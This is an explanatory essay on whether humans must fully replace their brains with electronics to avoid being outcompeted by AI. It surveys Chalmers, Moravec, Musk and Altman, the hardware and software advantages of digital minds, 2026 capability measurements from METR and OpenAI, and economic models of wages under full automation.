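# Must humans become fully cybernetic to avoid being outcompeted by machines, or is partial symbiosis enough?

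## What is the claim that humans must become machines?

The claim that humans must become machines combines a forecast with advice. The forecast is that electronic minds, or thinking systems that run on computer hardware, will become so much more capable than people that anyone who still thinks with living tissue will lose out to them. These minds would include AI systems that engineers designed from scratch and perhaps copies of human brains. The advice is to give up the living tissue, either by replacing the brain part by part with electronics or by scanning it and running the copy on a computer. A person who did this would be fully cybernetic, meaning that electronics would do all of their thinking. An older, milder proposal is that people can keep their living brains and still compete by working closely with machines, with or without implants. Much of the public discussion about "merging"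 with AI fails to distinguish between the two proposals.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, asked what place people would have in a world with machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He saw four options: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He set aside extinction as undesirable from a self-interested point of view. Under isolation, people would have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side had moved into a virtual world. Chalmers expected many people to dislike this, and likened it to a culture that blinds itself to progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, people would share a world with the machines and interact with them as inferiors. He doubted that this could work, since the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and he thought it would make human lives much less significant.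 He allowed that inferiority might look better if the machines valued human happiness above all else, but even then he much preferred a world in which people and machines were peers.

That leaves integration, in which people become superintelligent by enhancing their brains or by emulating them on a computer and enhancing the emulation. Chalmers concluded that to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems in the long run, "we will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely." *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), an excerpt from the earlier paper, opens with the same sentence.

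The conclusion is only about what matching the machines would take, and it is qualified with "probably". On whether people have to match them, Chalmers mostly appealed to what people would find desirable. Only the remark about speed suggests that people might be unable to hold second place, rather than just unhappy with it. A reader who would accept a comfortable second place will find little reason in the passage to give up their brain. Elsewhere in the paper, Chalmers noted that people and AI systems with bodies might compete for space and energy, but he raised this as a reason to build early AI inside virtual worlds and did not use it in his case for integration.

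### The argument in five premises

Even if matching the machines requires a new kind of brain, Chalmers did not supply all the steps needed to conclude that people must adopt one or lose their place. The list below reconstructs the argument in five steps. None of the writers it draws on lays out the argument this way, and most assert only some of the steps.

- The disadvantage premise: electronic minds will far exceed biological brains in the abilities that matter.
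- The competition premise: unless something prevents it, the less capable side loses its place.
- The bottleneck premise: in a hybrid, a single working system made of a living brain and electronics, the biological part holds the whole back, so partial measures fail.
- The timing premise: complete replacement of the brain can arrive before the contest is over.
- The survival premise: what comes out of complete replacement is still the person, and can itself compete.

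Disadvantage, competition and bottleneck are meant to show that complete replacement is necessary. Disadvantage is the claim that humans are weaker than machines, competition is the claim that the weaker side loses, and bottleneck is the claim that keeping the brain and adding electronics to it would not be enough. Timing and survival are meant to show that complete replacement would work. Someone could accept that replacement is necessary but deny that it would work, and would then have to conclude that people will lose whatever they do. The word "must" in the popular version of the claim tends to hide this possibility, because people normally assume that following advice helps.

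The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If the competition premise fails, because laws or property rights protect the weaker side or because the machines are aligned AI (systems that reliably pursue what the people they serve want), then even a huge disadvantage in ability does people little harm, and nobody needs an implant or a new brain. If competition is real but the bottleneck premise fails, then partial symbiosis, a lasting partnership in which a living brain and machines depend on each other, may be enough. The premises can also hold in part. For example, a living brain might slow a hybrid badly in one kind of work and hardly at all in another.

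Chalmers spoke of the long run and allowed that either enhanced humans or machines might become superhuman first. He preferred that enhanced humans come first, and his first maxim for handling the transition is to build human-based AI first, if possible. Alternatively, machines might come first and enhance people afterwards, perhaps because their designers had made them value doing so. This second order is hard to use in an argument from competition, because machines that care enough about people to rebuild their minds would presumably also care enough not to push them aside in the meantime, so people could wait or decline. The claim that replacement is *necessary* is strongest when the machines or their owners are indifferent or hostile, because becoming superhuman after the machines would then be fatally late.

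The survival premise involves two questions that writers often conflate. The first is whether the person would survive, which Chalmers divided into whether the copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same individual. The second is whether the copy could compete. An exact copy of an ordinary brain would have an ordinary mind, perhaps a faster one, and would still face rivals engineered for the job. Chalmers therefore wrote of emulation *followed by* enhancement.

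### Degrees of integration

Between using a calculator and having no brain tissue left there is a good deal of room. In order of depth:

1. Separate tools. A person picks up a calculator or a search engine for a task and puts it down again.
2. Constant AI assistance. An AI system is always at hand, and the person plans, writes and decides with its help as a matter of course.
3. Implants that read. Electrodes in the head pick up signals from the brain and pass them to a machine.
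4. Implants that also write. The device sends signals into the brain as well as taking them out.
5. Partial replacement. Electronics take over work that some of the brain's own tissue used to do, and the rest of the brain carries on around them.
6. Complete replacement. No living brain tissue remains. The person has got there through gradual substitution or through whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would (also called an upload).

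Implants of either kind are brain-computer interfaces. Partial symbiosis ranges from constant assistance to partial replacement, so it does not require surgery. The entrepreneur Elon Musk would count most people as partly symbiotic already. In an interview described in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that phones, computers and watches form a "digital tertiary layer" on the mind. As a modest possible first use for an implant, he described electrodes in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, sending signals past a severed stretch of spinal cord to small controllers near the muscles.

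The scale measures only what happens to the brain, so a living brain in a wholly artificial body would still count as a hybrid. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) considered this transplant in *After Life* and rejected it. He thought it would remove most physical limits but not the biggest handicap, "the limited and fixed intelligence of the human brain."

The further a person goes, the harder it is to turn back. Anyone can put down a phone, at least in principle, and surgeons can remove some implants, but nobody gets back tissue that a surgeon has cut away. At every degree short of complete replacement, living tissue still has to do part of the thinking, so the bottleneck premise can apply. Writers who believe that premise therefore see the first five degrees as versions of the same inadequate remedy, while those who doubt it see a range of options that may differ greatly in how well they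 work.

### What "outcompeted" can mean

Writers on this subject use "outcompeted", or words like it, for three different losses: income, control and survival.

People lose income when machines do their work better or more cheaply and nobody will pay them enough to live on. Musk spoke about mass unemployment at a summit in Dubai in February 2017, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk worries about a future of dangerous robots and unemployable humans* (2017). People lose control when they no longer decide how the world runs, whether power passes to the machines or to a small group that owns them. *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, finds it hard to imagine people keeping their "collective grasp on the world" without new technologies, and expects one of these to be an accelerated fusion of humans and machines. Musk told Axios that he wanted a brain implant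 partly to keep governments and large corporations from monopolizing digital intelligence, which is also a worry about control, but by other people rather than by machines.

Survival is the plainest of the three. Musk compared people to other primates, saying that *Homo sapiens* pushed the rest into very small habitats once it became much smarter than them, and that the same might happen to us. The comparison is weaker evidence about extinction than it sounds, because gorillas and orangutans still exist, although there are few of them and they have lost nearly all control over where they live. Their situation is closer to what Chalmers calls inferiority than to what he calls extinction.

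Humans can also suffer one of these losses without the others. A pensioner earns no wage and may live well and vote. A population could keep its comforts for centuries under rulers it had no power to remove. Losing income might lead to losing control, and losing control to losing everything, but each of those links is a claim about politics and economics that needs its own support. The standard a person must meet to avoid each loss also differs. To keep an income, someone needs to be worth their pay at something. To keep control, they need votes, rights or property that others go on honouring. To survive, they need food, land and energy that nobody stronger takes away. It isn't obvious that any of these requires equality with the machines, which is what Chalmers's sentence was about.

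### How the claim developed

The word "cyborg" originally meant something close to the opposite of the modern claim. Clynes and Kline (1960), in *Cyborgs and Space*, proposed it for a body with artificial parts that regulate it automatically in a new environment. They were trying to solve the problem of surviving in the vacuum of space, not of competing with a rival intelligence. Taking a bubble of earthly air along seemed to them as precarious as a fish taking some water with it onto land, so they suggested altering the traveller. Their example was a small capsule under the skin that releases a drug at a steady rate for months. Researchers had already implanted one in a rat, and Clynes and Kline wanted to connect such capsules to sensors so that they could adjust blood pressure or respond to radiation. An astronaut who had to manage all this by hand would be "a slave to the machine". The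 cyborg's devices would manage it for him, so that he could keep his living brain and use it for what Clynes and Kline valued, which was exploring, creating, thinking and feeling.

By the late 1980s some writers had come to see the brain as the weak part. Moravec made the case in his book *Mind Children* (1988), from which he adapted *After Life*, and argued that half-measures would fall short. Genetic engineering might produce better people, but they would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure. They would also still think with neurons that switch less than a thousand times a second, while the computer components of his day switched billions of times. Such a superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". He rejected the transplant into a robot body for the reason already given. So he imagined a surgeon who simulates the brain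 layer by layer on a computer and removes each layer once the simulation has taken over its work.

This is nearly the full bottleneck premise. Moravec, however, was bothered by the thought of a long life spent listening to ultra-intelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He wanted people to be able to take part, and his motive had little to do with losing a contest.

The cyberneticians Valentin Turchin and Cliff Joslyn explicitly used the language of competition in a short manifesto, *The Cybernetic Manifesto (Part I)*. (Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines.) It was published in the journal *Kybernetes* in 1990, and Principia Cybernetica's online version, *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, is dated October 1989. Turchin and Joslyn predicted that some people would join their nervous systems directly into "human super-beings" and become immortal.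 Joining would be voluntary, and probably only a small part of humanity would do it. Everyone else would live on as "human plankton", unable to compete with the integrated part, which would eventually control the universe.

Turchin and Joslyn's prediction differs from the present-day claim because the winners are other humans, and the losers lose control but not their lives. The manifesto points out that plankton is still abundant. The scheme also did not clearly call for complete replacement. Principia Cybernetica's companion page, *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, describes hybrids that might combine organic tissue with electronic networks, in which the border between the two no longer matters. Turchin and Joslyn thus offered a competition premise without committing to a bottleneck premise.

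Musk's version, from the 2017 Dubai summit, has the same gap. Fortune (2017) reported that he told people to expect a closer merger of biological and digital intelligence, and said the difficulty was "mostly about bandwidth", above all how slowly a person can get information out of the brain. He said a fast interface might solve "the control problem and the usefulness problem". Yet the merger he proposes is an implant in a living brain. He accepts that machines will be far superior and that this puts humans in danger, but he thinks the bottleneck is the connection between brain and machine, whereas Moravec and Chalmers think it is the brain tissue itself. Better electrodes would go a long way if Musk is right, but the brain they connect to the machine would still be slow if Moravec and Chalmers are.

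In the same year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave the idea its current name in his essay *The Merge*. He held that the merge had already begun, since phones, social media feeds and search engines were steering what people do and think, and that it probably could not be stopped. He favoured going along with it because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so it would be better to have "one team". Otherwise people might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do.) But Altman was loose about what counts as a merge, which he said could mean electrodes in the brain or everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. The second is constant AI assistance on the scale above. It is hard to see how such a friendship would settle a struggle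 for dominance unless the chatbot were already well disposed to people, and then the friendship would not be what settled it.

On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted "to build tools to augment and elevate people", and not entities to replace them. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) contrasts this with the 2017 essay and with a 2016 remark to *The New Yorker*, in which Altman called uploading brains to the cloud the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge and said he would love it. Torres reads the essay as offering humanity two outcomes, elimination or absorption into the digital world, and so finds the new statement hard to believe. The essay is less strict than that, since it counts close friendship with a chatbot as a form of merging. It was also about a different worry, which species would be in charge, whereas the 2026 post came amid fears about jobs. In the post,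 Altman said that the gloomier forecasts about work were probably exaggerated in the long run, as Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman dice che OpenAI non vuole sostituirci con l'AI* reports.

Altman's emphasis has since shifted. In 2017 he thought a merge was probably the best case available. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that in September 2026 Altman described human control over AI as something to keep, and warned against losing it to powerful systems or to a few of their owners.

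## What advantages do electronic minds have over biological brains?

Moravec supported the disadvantage premise, that electronic minds will far outdo living brains, mainly by comparing how fast neurons and computer components switch. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a fuller list of ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software, in the third chapter of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage.

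### Speed, size and memory

According to Bostrom, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres per second. Electronic processors can communicate by light, which travels about 2.5 million times faster. An article in the journal *Science China Information Sciences*, which Rambler's *Эволюция человека не успевает за развитием ИИ, считают ученые* summarises in Russian, gives similar figures for the brain, with 100 to 200 firings a second and signal speeds of 1 to 100 metres per second.

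Slow signals limit how large a brain can usefully grow. If any two parts must exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, nerve fibres allow a brain about 60 centimetres across, while light allows a machine about 1,500 kilometres across. The human brain is much smaller than 60 centimetres, so other limits evidently apply first, and Bostrom mentions skull volume and the body's energy supply. A computer's owner can fill a warehouse with processors and connect it to another. Size alone is worth little, however, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times as large as a human's.

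Human working memory holds four or five items at a time. Bostrom cited an estimate that long-term memory holds about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, which is less than a cheap phone holds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, points out that current AI systems can take in several books within seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. Unlike processors, brains also tire after a few hours of work and begin to decline after a few decades.

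### Why a faster clock is not a faster mind

This doesn't mean that a machine thinks ten million times faster than a person, because the brain's tens of billions of slow neurons work at the same time. Bostrom notes that anything the brain does in under a second can take at most about a hundred sequential steps, so it has to do an enormous number of things in parallel. A processor core does billions of steps in sequence, but each achieves very little.

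Comparing total work is fairer. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many floating point operations a second (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplying two decimal numbers) a computer would need to do everything a brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and used several methods, including modelling what the brain's mechanisms do and scaling up from computer systems that do part of the visual cortex's work. He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10%. The second figure is a million times the first, and he called his calculations back-of-the-envelope.

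Carlsmith thought that about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would probably be enough to match a brain. A V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 at the time, could do around a tenth of that, even though its clock ran millions of times faster than any neuron fires. The Fugaku supercomputer could do 400 times Carlsmith's estimate, but it cost about $1 billion.

To match a brain, a computer also needs memory and software, not just fast arithmetic. Eugene Izhikevich's large brain simulation had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step because he lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the strength of every connection. Even with enough speed and memory, a computer still needs the right software, which Carlsmith thought might be very hard to create.

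An electronic mind's speed advantage therefore depends on the task. In a long chain of simple steps, such as adding up a million numbers, the machine keeps most of its advantage in clock speed. The advantage is smaller but still large in recognising pictures. One image-recognition program that Carlsmith mentions needs about 10<sup>10</sup> operations per image, so a V100 at full speed could label roughly 10,000 images a second. But plenty of work involves waiting for a chemical reaction or a customer's reply, and a faster thinker has to wait just as long. Genewein and colleagues distinguish between using extra computing power to run one line of thought faster and using it to run more lines at once. The second helps only when the work divides into independent pieces.

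*How smart could a superintelligence get?* (If Anyone Builds It) assumes that a machine needs a thousand transistor operations for each neural one, to make some allowance for the differences between transistors and neurons. The machine would still be at least ten thousand times faster than a brain, provided it had enough hardware to do every neuron's work in parallel and software as good as the brain's. This is an estimate of what electronics might eventually allow, and it doesn't describe any existing system.

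### Copying, editing and sharing

A digital mind exists as a file, and most of the software advantages follow from that. Its owner can make an exact copy that knows everything the original has learned, whereas a human child is born helpless and without its parents' knowledge. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom add the condition that hardware must be available to run the copy. The owner can also keep backups, pause a mind for years, or move it to a better computer. Genewein and colleagues give the example of an AI system that its operators switch off for most of a long space voyage.

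The second advantage is that electronic minds are easier to edit. Bostrom imagined a researcher adding neurons to one area of an emulated brain, or making the existing ones more excitable, to see what happens. Such experiments would be much harder on a living brain, and the researcher could not restore an earlier version if they went badly. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, thought that the ease of modifying minds would greatly affect how quickly a digital mind could exploit its other advantages. Changing the numbers inside an AI model is easy, but predicting what a change will do is much harder, so being able to edit a mind is not enough to improve it.

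The third advantage is shared memory. In Bostrom's example, a billion copies of a program update one another periodically, so each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. This requires a common format for memories. He expected the first emulated brains to lack one, so an uploaded person could have backups and copies without being able to swap skills with anyone. Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems of identical design can pool the adjustments each makes as it learns. They add that a recording of someone else's actions may not teach a learner everything it needs to act well.

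Copies could also cooperate unusually well. Bostrom described a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with one common goal, which would avoid much of the friction in human organisations. But if the original was wrong about something, every copy would make the same mistake and none would be likely to notice it. Copies that kept learning separately might also come to want different things.

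His last software advantage is new built-in abilities. Seeing takes far more computation than geometry, but people find it easier because the brain has specialised machinery for vision. A designer could give an artificial mind comparable machinery for engineering or business strategy.

### Doubling a workforce

Suppose a company has 1,000 trained engineers and wants 2,000. If an engineer needs about five years of training after school, at about $50,000 a year for teaching and living costs, training another thousand would take five years and cost $250 million. (The company could hire from its rivals instead, but that wouldn't add to the world's supply of engineers.) If each engineer then costs $200,000 a year to employ, the new thousand would add $200 million a year to the company's costs.

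Now suppose the workforce consists of copies of one AI system. The second thousand copies need no training. The company can start them the same day if computers are available. Otherwise, it has to wait for someone to make chips or build a data centre.

The copies do cost money to run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) a day at OpenAI's public list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. If one AI worker costs $2,400 a day for 250 working days, it costs $600,000 a year, and a thousand of them cost $600 million. On these assumptions the AI workforce is three times as expensive to employ as the human one, even though it was free to train. Nobody has established that $2,400 of agent use equals one engineer's output,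 so the true ratio could easily be higher or lower.

The price will probably fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold each year. If the price fell at that rate, each AI worker would cost $150,000 after one year and $37,500 after two, well below the engineer's pay. The researchers add that spending might fall more slowly, because better models may need more computing power, and both sides in contests such as cyber-defence may respond to cheaper AI by using much more of it.

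The gap widens each time the company expands. Going from 2,000 engineers to 4,000 takes another five years and 2,000 more people with the aptitude for the job, while doubling the number of copies takes only more hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that lasted for a decade, developers could run about ten billion copies for each one running today. They present this as a hypothetical, and ten more years of such growth in spending is a lot to assume. But even if the total increase were a thousand times smaller, the human workforce could not grow nearly as fast.

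### What the brain does well

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Estimates of the power a computer would need to reach Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second range from about 250 watts, for a modern chip doing simple arithmetic at its peak rate, to about 200 kilowatts on less favourable assumptions. By these estimates, the brain uses roughly 12 to 10,000 times less power. Genewein and colleagues accept that analog computing, which works with continuous signals, could in principle use less energy than digital computing.

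When people and machines compete on cost, the brain's energy efficiency matters less than one might expect. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the computer's electricity would cost between 2.5 cents and $20 an hour, and many people earn at least $20 an hour. A worker also needs more than the brain's 20 watts. The rest of the body uses several times as much energy as the brain, and people need housing and sleep. Such efficiency would matter more in a small robot that has to carry its own battery, or if energy became so scarce that people and machines had to compete for it.

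People also learn from much less experience. According to Carlsmith, the program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing about 5 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for thirty years would play about 110,000. Copying weakens this advantage too, because developers have to train a program only once, however many copies they run. People keep the advantage where experience is rare or slow to get, as in a new kind of crisis or a field where each experiment takes years.

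Genewein and colleagues also discuss N. Lawrence's argument that human brains have benefited from taking in and giving out information slowly, because this forced people to form compact models of the world and of each other. A machine that can exchange data rapidly may never need such models, and so may never form them. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems some of these abstractions, but it is unclear whether it gives them enough.

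Finally, a brain comes with a body that can heal its own cuts and has hands that can stitch a wound or rewire a house. Electronic minds need robots, or people willing to work for them, to do such physical work. This advantage could protect many jobs for a time, whatever happens to wages elsewhere. But because it belongs to the body, it does little to show that a living brain will keep up in planning, science or strategy.

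### The central nervous system argument

Stewart's *The human biological advantage over AI* (2024; final version in *AI & Society*, 2025) makes a more ambitious case for biology. He argues that humans' lasting advantage is the central nervous system, which ties the mind to the body and the physical world. In his view, it lets people feel pain, fear and love throughout the body, and these feelings let them understand what their actions do to others. Stewart thinks that only this understanding can support a lasting ethical system, and that only beings with such a system are fit to lead.

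An AI system might imitate empathy perfectly, but so can a psychopath, who stops pretending once it is no longer useful. Even a conscious machine would not be enough for Stewart if it could not feel. He does not believe engineers could make a machine feel, because a nervous system has to grow together with the heart, skin and lungs it connects. Reproducing the evolution behind it would probably take an analogue computer the size of the solar system and several hundred million years.

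Even if Stewart is right about all of this, his argument doesn't refute the disadvantage premise. He accepts that AI systems may become better than people at almost everything. His argument is about who *deserves* to lead, but the case for becoming a machine depends on who would end up leading. A lack of conscience does not reliably stop anyone from winning, and Stewart himself says that psychopaths are sometimes much better than other people at gaining trust. If powerful machines would resemble psychopaths, people would have no more reason to expect to win a contest with them, though they would have more reason to fear one.

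Stewart's case that biology is impossible to simulate is also weak. An engineer copying a nervous system would not obviously have to rerun evolution, just as a factory can copy a tool without repeating the centuries of trial and error behind its design. Stewart argues that one-dimensional digital code cannot represent the three-dimensional shapes on which living cells depend, but AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts the shapes of proteins well enough that Genewein and colleagues cite it as an example of superhuman performance in a single field.

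It is harder to say whether a simulated nervous system would feel anything. Stewart quotes the claim that simulating a brain doesn't make it conscious, just as simulating a flight doesn't make anything fly. That may be true, but a simulation could still compete if it guided behaviour as feelings do. The question matters much more to the survival premise, because if feeling requires living nerves, anyone who replaced theirs would lose what Stewart thinks is most worth keeping.

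### Where AI stood in late 2026

Physical advantages show what electronic minds could become, but not how capable they are now. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures current ability with a "time horizon": the length of software task, based on how long it takes people, that a system completes half the time. This length doubled about every four months on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as they lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

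Some results from AI systems are remarkable. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. AI systems also helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Few people could do any of this so quickly. A computer can do much of the checking in all of these tasks.

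AI systems do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's update of 20 November, included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America, relaying *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is difficult when success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm.

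Ordinary research work at AI companies falls in between. OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that, over the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a human to intervene at least once.

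Naam uses data of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to calculate that AI systems can handle real tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google if 80% success is required. Extrapolations from METR's chart give figures 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks, since an expert might finish one up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR has in mind. The rest suggests that real work is messier than test questions. This is good evidence that current systems are unreliable, and a reason not to treat test scores as a measure of work. It is weaker evidence about how reliable they will be in a few years, because success on OpenAI's longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

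The broadest measurement so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. In informal polls, employees had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence.

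Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that higher spending and other inputs could account for much of it. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the following twelve months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

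## Do less capable humans lose their income and control?

Even if machines become better than people at everything, people may still have something to sell. Poor countries trade with rich ones that are more productive in every industry, and both sides gain. Anyone who assumes that the weaker side loses by default therefore has to explain why trade with machines would turn out worse.

### Comparative advantage

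A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if they give up less of other things to make it than other producers do. Even a producer who is slower at every task can have one.

Suppose that in an hour an AI instance (one running copy of an AI system) can make either 100 units of product A or 10 units of product B, while a person can make one unit of either. The instance gives up 10 units of A for each unit of B it makes, and the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in B, although the instance makes it ten times as fast.

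How much this is worth depends on how many instances there are. Suppose there are only a few, nobody can add more, and A sells for $3. An instance earns its owner $300 an hour by making A, so the owner won't switch it to B unless B sells for at least $30. If people alone can't make enough B to satisfy buyers, its price will rise to $30, and a person who makes it will earn $30 an hour, ten times what they would earn by making A.

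Now suppose that anyone can run another instance for $2 an hour. Owners will keep adding instances until each product sells for what it costs to make, which is $0.02 for A and $0.20 for B. The person still has a comparative advantage in B and can find work making it, but an hour of that work is now worth $0.20. As Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trading, but it doesn't show that the weaker side gains enough to live on.

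An hour's pay still buys 10 units of A after the wage falls from $30 to $0.20, so someone who wanted only things that machines make would be no poorer. The danger is that other things may not get cheaper, such as food grown on land that others want to use for computers. If a day's food still cost $5, a person earning $0.20 an hour would have to work 25 hours to buy it. If the price of food fell in the same proportion as that of A, it would take only ten minutes. Whether people can live on their wages may therefore depend more on land and energy than on how intelligent the machines are.

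AI agents are still fairly scarce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million of the most advanced agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. An agent that never stops works about four times as many hours as someone with a 40-hour week, so the advanced agents could match the hours of roughly 140 to 720 million full-time workers, compared with the several billion workers in the world. But Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, which suggests that scarcity won't protect wages for long.

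### What happens to wages in economic models

The example leaves out how machines make people more productive. Korinek and Suh built a model that includes this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task humans can. They divide all work into small tasks and rank these by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises exponentially.

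The tasks complement one another, so an economy needs some of each. At first automation raises wages, because machines do the easy tasks cheaply and people can concentrate on the rest. Later, people crowd into the few tasks left to them, and wages fall.

People stop being scarce when machines can do more than K/(K + L) of all tasks. K is the amount of capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is the amount of labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. This threshold is half of all tasks if capital and labour are equal, and about 91% if there is ten times as much capital as labour. Beyond it, employers use people and machines interchangeably and pay a unit of labour no more than a unit of capital.

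Wages can fall suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's calculations, which assumes ten times as much capital as labour and strongly complementary tasks, total wages climb steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks, then soon drop by about 85%. Nobody in that economy could have predicted the drop from the earlier trend in wages.

More capital raises wages, so the outcome depends on whether people build it faster than machines take over tasks. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases:

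| Scenario | Progress of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
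| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some hard ones always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The outcome depends mainly on whether there is a limit to how difficult human work can be. If there is, machines eventually pass it, and wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh point out that the brain's computing power is finite, which is a good reason to expect a limit. Laws or customs might still reserve some tasks for people.

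"Collapse" here means that wages fall to the return on capital. In the basic model, workers would earn the same amount if machines did nothing. They therefore lose the whole benefit of having machines to work with, but they still earn something.

Korinek and Suh also added an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Wages then always ended up at the return on capital, even if some tasks stayed human forever. In another version, machines also automated research, and wages rose along with everything else because technology improved so fast. No version includes both effects, so we can't use the model to determine which would be stronger.

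*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is more optimistic about wages. Restrepo assumes that computers will eventually be able to do any work at some finite cost, and that the supply of computing power will grow without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work (likely including energy production and science), which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work (likely including crafts and hospitality), which need not.

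In Restrepo's model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. The number of people is fixed, so any bottleneck work left only to them would hold back the growth of the whole economy. People can still do this work alongside the machines, but they earn only the value of the computing power that would replace them, which is $0.20 an hour in the example above. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than the cost of replacing them, because otherwise someone would replace them. As computing grows, labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

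Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before. They could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as they did before, so they would work outside it only if they earned at least as much there. The argument works if labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. But a real zone would also need farmland and energy, and its members might have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo accepts this, but thinks AGI would increase the supply of such inputs. He adds that people also own land and other scarce resources, so their combined income from labour and these resources would still rise, though someone who owns no land might not share in the gain.

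Aggregate figures can also hide what happens to individuals. In Restrepo's model, workers with a particular skill can see their pay drop suddenly when machines learn the last task that depended on it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that near full automation, total labour income can shrink because there are fewer jobs, even while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. That average excludes the people who lost their jobs.

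Barnett is more pessimistic. He guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. In the past, wages could not stay below what people needed to live on, because workers would starve and employers would have to pay the remaining workers more. If AI can replace workers completely, wages can fall as low as the cost of running the AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

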